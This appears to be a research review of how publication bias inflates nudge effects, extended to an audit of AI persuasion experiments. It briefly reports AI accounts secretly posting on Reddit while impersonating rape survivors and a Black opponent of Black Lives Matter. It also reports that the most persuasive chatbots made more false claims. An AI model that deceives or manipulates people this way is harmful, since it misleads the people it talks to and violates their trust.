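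DellaVigna and Linos kept the randomized trials that had a clear control group, offered no money and measured a yes-or-no outcome, and they excluded nudges that changed a default. That left 126 trials of 241 nudges, with 23.5 million participants. They applied the same rules to 102 papers from two earlier meta-analyses, which left 26 papers that tested 74 nudges on about 505,000 people.

In the earlier example of a nudge with a true effect of d = 0.10, the small studies that reached significance averaged 0.48. All the small studies together average 0.10, because those that underestimate the effect by chance balance those that overestimate it. A complete record includes both, so nobody has to guess how many studies are missing or what they found. Small samples still make the average less precise, but they don't push it upwards.

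A search of journals would have missed most of these trials, since 87% had not appeared in any working paper or publication. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in the *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"*, looked separately at 16 trials that had become academic papers. The average effect in those trials was 0.97 points, and a correction for selective publication lowered it to 0.36, further from the full record's average of 1.4. Such corrections can rarely be checked against a complete average. However, 16 trials are too few to discredit the method, and they may have tested weaker nudges than the rest.

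The record covers only the trials the units ran. Agencies decided whether to work with them, and the units favoured projects with usable data and large enough samples. But a large effect in the first trial with an agency did not lead to more trials there, so the units don't seem to have concentrated on agencies where nudging was easy.

### How big 1.4 points is

In the government trials, 17.3% of people took the action without a nudge, and nudges raised that by 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 8%. In the academic trials, nudges raised the rate by 8.7 points from a base of 26.0%, a relative increase of about 33%. The academic effect is therefore about six times as large in percentage points and four times as large in relative terms.

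The median effect was 0.5 points, and three quarters of the nudges had effects no larger than the 1.4-point average. A few very successful nudges, including reminders to pay a sewer bill, pulled the average up. Thirteen of the 241 nudges had statistically significant negative effects, about twice as many as chance would produce if no nudge had any effect, so some probably backfired.

These figures help with the dispute over whether the true effects of nudges follow a normal curve. About 81% of the government estimates are positive, and unpublished failures can't explain this. DellaVigna and Linos fit the data much better when they replaced a single normal curve with two groups of trials, 78% with an average effect of 0.35 percentage points and 22% with an average of 5.09. Replication Index was right to doubt the symmetrical curve, at least for nudges of this kind, although the overall average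 effect is still small.

Whether a gain of 1.4 points is worth it depends on the cost. The agency usually sends the letter anyway, so improving it adds almost nothing to the cost per recipient. The main expense is staff time, which averaged 5.8 person-months per trial. If a person-month costs $10,000 and the agency sends the improved letter to 100,000 people, it pays about $42 for each additional person who acts. With 10,000 recipients, it pays about $420, which might be worthwhile for a vaccination but not for a parking fine. An agency can also test several letters and adopt the best one, although luck will tend to inflate the winner's estimated effect somewhat.

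### Where the other seven points went

The gap between the two averages is 7.3 points. To find out how much of it comes from selective publication, DellaVigna and Linos looked at the most significant nudge in each academic paper, because a paper that tests several nudges needs only one significant result to be published. They used its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, which must reach 1.96 to be significant. Nine papers had a value between 1.96 and 2.96, but only two had one between 0.96 and 1.96. Sampling error doesn't produce such a sharp drop just below 1.96, and the government trials don't show one.

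Their model is an adaptation of the Andrews–Kasy method. It gives each paper the likelihood

$$L_i = \frac{p_i}{E[p_i]} \times f(\text{estimates}_i)$$

Here p is the probability of publication, which is 1 for a paper with a significant positive result and γ for any other. E[p] is the average of p over all the results the trial might have had, given its standard errors, and f is the distribution of estimates before selection. The analyst fits γ and the distribution of true effects to the 26 papers. The model gives less weight to a large estimate from a small published trial, because selective publication would often produce such an estimate even if the nudge had little effect.

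The best-fitting γ was 0.10, meaning that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to reach publication as one with a significant result. The corrected academic average was 3.89 points, so the share of the gap due to selective publication is

$$\frac{8.68 - 3.89}{8.68 - 1.39} \approx 66\%$$

A second version also adjusts for the nudges' features. It lowers the academic average to 3.05 points, which raises the share of the gap due to selective publication to 77%. It predicts that the academic nudges would have averaged about 1.5 points with the same mix of features as the government ones. This difference in features accounts for roughly another 20% of the gap, leaving very little unexplained. The published abstract combines the two versions and gives the share due to selective publication as "about 70 percent".

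With only 26 papers, these shares are imprecise. The 66% has a standard error of 26 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 15%. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of true effects. Assuming a single normal distribution gives a corrected average of 5.19 and a share of about 48%, but that distribution fits the academic results badly.

The clearest difference between the features of the academic and government nudges is in-person contact. It was used in 28% of the academic nudges, where its average effect was 14.8 points, and in less than 1% of the government ones. Academic nudges sent by letter averaged 1.7 points. Defaults can't explain the gap in effects, because neither set includes them. But one government trial that DellaVigna and Linos left out changed a default for 1.3 million people, and its two versions raised take-up by 9.4 and 11.2 points.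 Governments can evidently get effects as large as the academic ones when they use a strong enough nudge.

An ordinary regression that adjusts for features but not for selection cuts the gap from 7.3 points to 2.4, so features alone would explain 4.9 points. Selection alone would explain 4.8, and the two add up to more than the whole gap. They overlap because some kinds of nudge, such as in-person contact, are usually tested on small samples, and selection inflates the results of small trials most. Applying both adjustments in full would count part of the gap twice.

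Low power makes selection worse. The sample sizes that Dung cites, 484 for academic trials and 10,006 for government ones, are medians for a single treatment arm. An academic arm of typical size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points, and a government arm had the same chance of detecting 0.8. DellaVigna and Linos simulated what readers would see under other combinations:

| True effects as in | Sample sizes as in | Selective publication | Average published effect (pp) |
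|---|---|---|---|
| Academic trials | Academic trials | Yes | 7.33 |
| Academic trials | Government trials | Yes | 6.26 |
| Academic trials | Academic trials | No | 3.81 |
| Government trials | Academic trials | Yes | 3.35 |
| Government trials | Government trials | Yes | 2.43 |
| Government trials | Academic trials | No | 1.39 |
| Government trials | Government trials | No | 1.40 |

Without selection for significant results, small samples barely change the published average for the government nudges (1.39 against 1.40). With selection, they raise it from 2.43 to 3.35. Large samples don't remove the inflation, because nudges differ in how well they work. Even if every trial measured its effect precisely, journals that preferred significant results would mostly publish the nudges that work. Each published effect would be about right, but the average would still be too high for a nudge picked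 at random.

Before releasing the results, DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people to forecast them. For the government trials, the median academic predicted 4.0 points and the median nudge-unit practitioner 1.95. For the journal trials, the academics were more accurate, with a median forecast of 7.0 compared with the practitioners' 3.3. Each group seems to have extrapolated from the trials it knew. The academics' optimism may also explain why they used small samples, as in the feedback loop that Gelman describes.

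### Testing many nudges at once

A megastudy is another way to avoid selective publication. Many teams each design an intervention, and one large experiment tests them all on the same population, measures the same outcome, and reports every result. Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* describes one that tried 54 four-week programmes on more than 60,000 members of an American gym chain. According to *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. That range excludes the programmes without a significant effect, so a gym should not expect the same gain from a new programme. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would do best.

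*A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (2021) tested 19 text messages on 47,306 patients who were due to see a doctor. On average, the messages raised flu vaccination by 5% in relative terms, somewhat less than the 8% in the government trials. The most effective messages told patients that a shot was already reserved for them. Adding a more generous offer doesn't always help, as *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* found.

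### One text message, five effects

The choice of outcome can change an estimate as much as selective publication does. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, reanalysed a trial in which UCLA Health, a Californian healthcare provider, texted patients a reminder to book a COVID-19 vaccination there. The trial had 187,134 participants, and the same message had all of these effects:

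| Outcome | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Booked at UCLA Health within 6 days | 4.4 |
| Booked at UCLA Health within 4 weeks | 3.0 |
| Vaccinated at UCLA Health within 4 weeks | 2.8 |
| Vaccinated anywhere in California within 4 weeks | 1.0 |
| Vaccinated anywhere in California within 8 weeks | 0.5 (not significant) |

Much of the 2.8 points came from people who would otherwise have gone to a pharmacy or another clinic. The provider may care about the 2.8 points, but the relevant figure for public health is 1.0 or 0.5.

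Saccardo and colleagues also compared 65 academic trials with 58 government ones, using some of the same data as DellaVigna and Linos. The academic trials more often counted only one way of taking the action, or stopped counting within a week. Their participants also tended to be more likely to act without a nudge. Adjusting for these differences reduced the gap between academic and government effects from 5.7 points to 3.0. This evidence is correlational, but the associations remained after the team corrected for publication bias. Some of the gap that DellaVigna and Linos attribute to selective publication may therefore come from differences in how trials measured outcomes and who took part.

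Stated intentions are even easier to change. Before a later booster campaign at UCLA Health, researchers wrote messages that corrected misconceptions about the vaccine. In an online experiment with 1,774 people, these messages raised the intention to get a booster by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a plain message. When the provider texted patients, a plain reminder increased vaccinations, but the corrective messages had no detectable additional effect in a comparison of about 111,000 people.

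### Four causes of shrinkage

An effect can shrink between a published study and a large programme because some studies were never published, the programme used a weaker version of the treatment, it reached different people, or the effect faded over time. Unpublished studies distort only the published average. The other three causes change the true effect, so correcting for publication bias can't remove them, and they apply even to a large preregistered trial that reports every result.

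The treatment often gets weaker because the strong version is impractical for large numbers of people. A researcher can send assistants to talk to a few hundred people, but an agency with a million clients sends a letter. Academics and nudge-unit staff rated how close their trials came to the ones they had wanted to run, on a scale from 1 to 5. Academics gave an average of 4 and nudge-unit staff an average of 3. These ratings explained little of the gap in effects once the comparison covered only trials with academic involvement, so the kind of nudge probably matters more than small compromises in carrying it out.

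Differences between people can be just as important. Saccardo and colleagues compare two projects that encouraged people to claim government benefits with messages designed to create a sense of ownership. One recruited people already using a partner's website to access another benefit, and the messages raised the share who started a claim by up to 8.9 percentage points. The other found eligible people through income records, and the gain was 0.17 points. In the control groups, 5% to 7% of the first population started a claim, compared with 0.5% of the second. Across the trials they collected, effects were largest where roughly 30% of people would have acted without a nudge. Reminders help people who intend to act but forget, and do little for those who are opposed or would act anyway.

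Effects fade in two ways. Sometimes the treated group goes back to its old behaviour, as in the gym megastudy, where only about four of the 54 programmes (8%) had a measurable effect after the four weeks were over. Chance alone would produce one or two. In other cases the control group catches up. By eight weeks, 38.8% of the patients who got no vaccine reminder had been vaccinated somewhere in California, up from 30.2% at four weeks, and the reminder's advantage had halved. The reminder had mostly led people to get vaccinated sooner, which is still useful in an epidemic.

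Defaults are the strongest nudges, but their effects also shrink over time. Automatic enrolment puts new employees into a retirement savings plan unless they opt out. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that among workers hired before such a policy, participation rose from about 25% in the first month to 80% by month 20 without automatic enrolment. Comparing these workers with automatically enrolled ones in the first few months therefore exaggerates the lasting difference.

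Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, also tracked what happened to savings after enrolment. Employees often change jobs, sometimes before they are entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and they withdraw a large part of their savings when they leave. Many also decline the automatic annual increases in contributions that some plans include. In a summary of an earlier version, Laibson and Beshears (2024) report that only 39% of employees with that default accepted the first increase. They estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6% of income. InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find* gives the previous estimate as 2.2%.

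At firms that introduced automatic enrolment and annual contribution increases together, the estimated gain in savings was 3.5% of income under optimistic assumptions and 0.8% based on employees' actual behaviour, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*.

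## Checking AI persuasion studies for selective reporting

AI persuasion research has no complete record of trials like the one the two nudge units kept, so an audit has to start from published studies and look for signs of unpublished ones.

### What the meta-analyses can detect

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the seven studies that Tadepalli describes. They searched five databases up to 22 May 2025 for experiments comparing a language model with human persuaders, and found 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. The average difference was g = 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Because g here compares AI with people, a value near zero means that the two persuaded about equally well, not that AI had no effect.

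The results varied a lot, and an estimated 76% of that variation (I²) comes from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. If the 12 estimates were equally precise, AI's true advantage would have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so AI would be ahead by about 0.2 in some settings and behind by about as much in others.

Egger's test found that small studies gave systematically different results (p = .018), but trim-and-fill added no missing studies. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low, but these tests cannot establish that. Trim-and-fill usually corrects too little, so its null result is a poor reason to set aside a positive Egger's test. One small study stands out on the funnel plot for its large advantage for AI. Hölbling and colleagues suggest that the AI did so well because it had personal information about its audience. That may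 be right, but chance could also produce such a result in a small study.

Both methods also look for studies missing from one side of the plot. In nudge research, the unwelcome result was that the nudge failed. But when a study compares AI with humans, a clear win for either is more newsworthy than a draw. If draws go unpublished, the funnel stays symmetrical but has too few studies in the middle. The average would be about right, but the variation between studies would be exaggerated, so some of that 76% could come from selection.

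Some results are missing simply because the papers left out necessary statistics. Of the 11 studies that had passed the checks on method, Hölbling and colleagues dropped four for this reason, after the authors were asked for the statistics and didn't supply enough of them. No funnel plot can show what those four studies would have added.

To explain the variation, the team fitted a regression with five coefficients: one for single messages rather than conversations, two for the topic and two for the family of AI model. None of these factors was significant when tested separately, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies. With only 12 estimates, this is very likely overfitting, meaning that the regression matches the quirks of these particular studies. Each of the seven studies has a different combination of format, topic and model, so the regression can adjust six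 numbers (the five coefficients and an intercept) to match seven study averages, and it could come close to almost any seven. Most other evidence of a bad fit would have to come from differences between two estimates in the same paper, which are usually similar.

The coefficients look like those of an overfitted model. GPT-3 models are 0.06 below GPT-4 models in the separate analysis but 0.22 above them in the combined one. The intercept implies that GPT-4 would beat humans by 0.44 in a conversation about health, which none of the seven studies tested. Hölbling and colleagues also warn about overfitting.

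Even after a perfect correction for bias, the average would still describe old systems. Five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four from GPT-4 and three from Claude 3.5 or 3.7, and most of the studies of the older models used a single written message. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, held conversations and were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. Literature reviews go out of date just as quickly. *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), published two months before those experiments, described models as roughly as persuasive as untrained people.

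The meta-analysis of seven studies leaves out some of the older evidence. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports a preregistered trial from 2024 that compared human messages with messages from 24 language models. The omitted trial had 25,982 participants, more than the seven studies combined.

### Other syntheses, other answers

Two years earlier, a much larger meta-analysis, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), reached a similar conclusion after pooling 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants. AI was about as persuasive as people overall, but less effective at changing participants' intentions. This is weak evidence about current chatbots, because the AI in these experiments included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, and the article appeared only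 about eight months after the launch of ChatGPT. The experiments averaged 446 participants. An experiment of that size, split into two equal groups, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, so most of these experiments could easily have missed a modest advantage for either side.

The choice of studies can change the answer. An earlier version of the Hölbling meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, covered eight studies and 20,184 participants and also found no significant difference. But Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *AUTOSYNTHESIS* when they gave much the same question to a system of AI agents that carries out meta-analyses automatically. The system pooled 20 estimates from eight studies, five of which were also in the Hölbling set, and found an average of 0.143 in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.059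 to 0.226.

Taherinezhad and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier meta-analysis, call the two conclusions broadly similar because the intervals overlap and the averages differ by less than 0.20. But the intervals overlap only from 0.059 to 0.093, and an average just above −0.18 would also have been within 0.20 of 0.02. Someone who read only the automated analysis would conclude that AI is more persuasive than people, but the manual one alone would lead them to conclude that it isn't.

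Part of the gap comes from the question, which also allowed comparisons with control messages that no human had written. Another part comes from a mistake, because one of the three additional studies measured whether people preferred AI-written messages, not whether the messages persuaded them. Egger's test was again significant (p = .006).

In *Generative AI in social media health communication*, a review of 33 studies, Merl, Schramm and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI-generated posts have a small advantage over human ones, getting 12% more interaction. But interaction isn't a measure of persuasion, because people also like and share posts they already agree with.

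These syntheses mostly compare AI with humans, so they can't show whether estimates of AI's effects relative to a control group are inflated. The individual experiments are better evidence on that question.

### Choices that preregistration leaves open

A preregistered plan limits what researchers can do after they see the data, but not how they arrived at the set-up they registered. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the choices available to researchers who use AI models as experimental subjects, including the model, the prompt wording, the settings and the rules for repeating a failed run. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether models' estimates drift towards an arbitrary number shown beforehand. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have chosen a version that produced either result.

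Testing another prompt costs pennies when a study has no human participants. Persuasion researchers have to pay participants, which limits how many prompts they can test. But they can still screen dozens on a small pilot sample, or ask another AI model to judge them, and then preregister only the best one. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares such searches to trying out statistical analyses until one is significant, and cites a warning about papers that leave out how many prompts failed. Vaccaro recommends that preregistrations also describe the pilot tests. She doesn't consider trying 15 prompts misconduct, but readers need to know about it.

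The room for choice is large, as differences within single studies show. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose among five books, and the researchers counted how many took a sponsored one. The table compares that result with others from the large political experiments:

| What varied | Lowest and highest result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4o | 8.6 and 11.8 points | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* |
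| Basic prompt or one that asks for facts and evidence | 8.3 and 10.6 points | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* |
| Policy issue (ten issues) | AI ahead of humans by 3.0 and 9.6 points | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Experimental condition (five conditions) | 22% and 61% chose a sponsored book | *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* |

Each of these papers reports its full range of results, so none of them reports selectively. A study that tests only one model on one issue could mislead, as could a news story that quotes only the 61%. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, likewise found clear differences among seven models, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Testing only Claude or only Grok would have given a different impression of how persuasive AI is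 in general.

Whether a prompt appears to succeed or fail can also depend on which outcome a paper reports. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a prompt that told the model to give information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign a petition.

Researchers can also choose which subgroup's results to report. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points across all participants and by 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed. Both figures are correct, but people who already agree have less room to move, so the second figure is a poor guide to the effect on a mixed audience.

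### The best of twenty prompts

Choosing the best result inflates it even when nobody hides the others. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts, each of which truly moves opinion by 9 points, and measures each with a standard error of 1 point. Some estimates will come out above 9 by luck and some below, and the winner is the luckiest. On average, the best estimate is

$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + SE \times m_k = 9 + 1 \times 1.87 \approx 10.9$$

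Here μ is the true effect and m_k is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws, m_k is 1.87. The lowest-scoring prompt would average about 7.1, so the team could report a gap of 3.7 points between prompts that work equally well. The highest-scoring prompt's 95% confidence interval would lie entirely above the true value in about 40% of such experiments, compared with 2.5% for a prompt chosen in advance.

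The inflation grows slowly with the number of prompts and in direct proportion to the standard error:

| Prompts tested | Average best estimate, SE of 1 point | Average best estimate, SE of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 16.5 |

If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a standard error of 1 point requires about 1,250 people in each group, and a standard error of 3 points requires about 140. The calculation assumes that the prompts' errors are independent. When all the prompts share one control group, chance error in that group shifts every estimate equally and doesn't affect which prompt ranks first, so the inflation is smaller.

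Real prompts do differ in their effects, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point around the average of 9, and the standard error is also 1, the best of 20 estimates averages 11.6, while the true effect of the winning prompt averages 10.3. Shrinkage methods correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average, and they move it further when the measurements are noisier. Here they would halve each estimate's distance from the average. Hackenburg and colleagues used such a method for the individual human persuaders in their study, and the best of the 318 estimates was still 4 points below the AI.

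The more reliable remedy is to retest the winning prompt or persuader on new people. Hackenburg and colleagues took their AI prompt from earlier research and tried it on fresh participants, so any luck that had helped the prompt win didn't carry over. They tested human persuaders the same way, using a tournament to select roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers. In new conversations, those workers moved opinion by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen workers. Because the conversations were new, lucky tournament scores can't explain the 2.5-point difference.

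In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a prompt asking for facts and evidence beat a basic prompt by 2.29 points. The interval, from 1.84 to 2.75, implies a standard error of about 0.23. With that standard error, picking the best of seven equally good prompts would produce a lead of only about 0.3 points, so most of the advantage must be real. A "best prompt" figure is much less suspicious when each group contains thousands of people than when the groups are small.

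The same paper's estimate for an AI designed to be as persuasive as possible, 15.9 points, comes from the 500 conversations expected to be most persuasive. Choosing those conversations by their results would have inflated the estimate, so the researchers used cross-fitting. They trained a statistical model on part of the data, used it to predict from the AI model, prompt and other features which of the remaining conversations would be most persuasive, and then measured the effect in those. A participant's own result therefore couldn't affect whether their conversation was selected. The 15.9 points are probably a fair estimate for the best combinations of these features, but the average combination achieved 9.4.

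### Results that stay in the drawer

AI developers can test persuasion on their own models and decide afterwards what to release. Outsiders don't know how many such tests exist. A strong result may alarm regulators but also advertise the model, so developers have reasons both to withhold it and to publish it. Moure and Strauss (2025), in *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)*, note that many developers' safety frameworks list persuasion as a key risk, but that little serious research examines its effects after a model's release. Most of the nudge units' trials had never appeared as papers, but no one can calculate a similar share for AI without the companies' records.

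Results can also disappear for reasons unrelated to what they show. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. Members post opinions for others to challenge and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. According to the draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI reply. "Generic" replies used only the post. "Personalized" replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts. "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and an AI judge picked one.

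The generic replies won a delta 17% of the time, the personalized ones 18% and the community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The draft describes the AI as three to six times as persuasive as people. One reason to doubt that comparison is that the team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded posts that later disappeared. Posters who found the replies unconvincing may have been more likely to delete their posts. In the worst case, where no deleted post would have produced a delta, the rates fall to about 8%, 8% and 4% if deletions were equally common in all three groups. Those rates are still above 3%, so deletions alone can't explain the gap.

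The human baseline is a bigger problem. Nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI replies. The 3% is an average over all top-level human comments, including quick, low-effort remarks, while each AI comment was chosen as the best of 16 drafts. The team also avoided posts that required recent knowledge. It adjusted for how quickly the comments appeared, but that deals with only one of the differences. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the design had no controls for bots, trolls or the way the forum awards deltas. The comparison among the three kinds of AI reply is sounder because it was randomized.

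The experiment became public in April 2025 and caused an outcry. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that some of the AI accounts had posed as rape survivors or as a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to prevent publication, according to the text of their post in the AI Incident Database. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit announced legal demands and that the principal investigator received a warning. The university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish.

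This is the reverse of ordinary publication bias. The result was large and striking, and its absence, if anything, makes the published effects look weaker. Preregistration didn't prevent the loss, though it can leave a public record that a study took place. News outlets around the world reported the "six times" figure, while outside researchers had no full paper or data to check it against.

### Which claims are most exposed

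Selective reporting is most likely to distort the results of small studies, as it was with nudges. With 150 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, an estimated effect must reach about 5.7 points to be statistically significant. That threshold matters little when a study compares persuasion with no persuasion, because the true effect may be 9 points or more. But the true difference between two kinds of persuasion may be only a point or two, so any significant estimate would greatly exaggerate its size.

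Claims about personalization usually depend on such comparisons. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, giving the model information about the participant added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point. With 150 people per group, a gain that small would be statistically significant only if the estimate were about 13 times too large. Detecting it reliably would take about 53,000 people per group, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for their initial opinions. In the Zurich data, personalized replies did only about 1 percentage point better than generic ones, which fits a small effect, but with roughly 160 posts per group the margin of error was about 8 points either way. Personalization may work better in other settings, but a large effect from a small study isn't good evidence that it does.

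"Best prompt" figures are the next most exposed to selective reporting, unless the researchers retested the winner or measured it very precisely. Average effects in very large preregistered trials are the least exposed. With a true effect of 9 points and a standard error of 0.5, practically every estimate is significant, so journals that favor significant results filter out almost nothing. Missing participants are a minor problem there too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 2% and 4% of people dropped out after assignment, whereas the Zurich team discarded 55% of its posts. The main results stayed the same when the researchers assumed that the dropouts hadn't changed their minds.

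Such an average can still depend on the set-up. For the first part of that study, the researchers chose ten issues with moderate initial support so that opinions could move in either direction. This makes sense for comparing AI models, but the same conversations would probably move opinion less on an issue where nearly everyone already agrees.

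## What the largest AI conversation experiments found

Most of the precise estimates of how far a conversation with an AI moves opinion come from three research projects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 models on British political issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots campaign for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The main estimates range from about 3 to about 13 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team compared its AI with.

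### Bigger models, extra training and better prompts

The British experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants answered three questions about a policy before and after the conversation. The conversation lasted nine minutes on average, although people could stop after two exchanges and still get paid. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but some people joined more than one of the three studies, so 42,357 different people took part.

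The weakest model, a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters, moved opinion by 1.2 points. The strongest, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved it by 11.8. Across all models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Among the models that their developers had fully trained, the gain was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so it's unclear whether more computing power made those models more persuasive.

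One complication is post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Companies don't disclose how they do it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.1 points, even though the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers' fitted line predicts about the same gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The team also tried post-training methods of its own. Training two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect. A reward model worked better. This is a second AI model that predicts how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction. The table compares the gain from this method with the gains from other changes:

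| Change | Effect before (pp) | Gain (pp) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, smaller Llama model | about 6 | about 3 | about 50% |
| Reward model, both Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Ten times the computing power (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |

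The abstract of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. The 51% seems to come from the smaller Llama model, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 in an earlier version of the paper. This matters for misuse because the model is small and free to download. But applying the same technique to a leading commercial model would add about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that the gain is smaller because a commercial model's drafts are too alike for selecting among them with a reward model to help much.

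The small gain from personalization fits earlier work. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between tailored and generic messages from GPT-4.

### Conversation against a written message

Some of the British participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points more than its message did (interval 1.45 to 4.43). The paper reports this as a relative gain of 41%, but its supplement puts the message's effect at 6.05 points, which would make the gain 49%. Conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion 3.60 points more than its message did (2.55 to 4.65), a relative gain of 52%.

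With both models, the written message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation and took much less time. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a back-and-forth exchange, because a nine-minute conversation usually contains far more argument than a 200-word message.

By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in its American studies. The two results may be compatible, because a study with too few people could easily miss a 3-point gap. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, or fewer if it adjusts for initial opinions.

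### More claims, more errors

To find out why some conversations persuaded more than others, the British team had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim, 466,769 in all. A version of the model with web search then rated each claim's accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, the automated counts and ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (correlations of 0.87 and 0.84). The automated check rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

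The prompts that produced more claims moved opinion further, by about 0.30 points per additional claim, but they tended to make the most persuasive models less accurate. When the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations that the team expected to be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall. At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which these conversations moved opinion more than average.

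The link between claims and persuasion may not be causal. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, but a prompt that asks for evidence can also change an argument's length, tone and structure. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

It is also unclear whether false claims make a chatbot more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the paper, suspects that a chatbot under pressure to supply more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). If so, the errors are a by-product of that pressure. The team tested whether false claims help by telling one model to make things up, and persuasion did not increase. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to reveal much about how false claims affect persuasion.

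### Campaigning for candidates in three countries

Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. The American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with it (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Before and after the conversation, they placed themselves on a scale from 0 (full preference for one candidate) to 100 (full preference for the other).

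The main estimate is the difference between people who talked with one side's AI and people who talked with the other side's. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also tested an AI that they had told not to use facts or evidence:

| Election | Participants | Difference between the two sides' AIs (pp) | Difference without facts (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | not tested |
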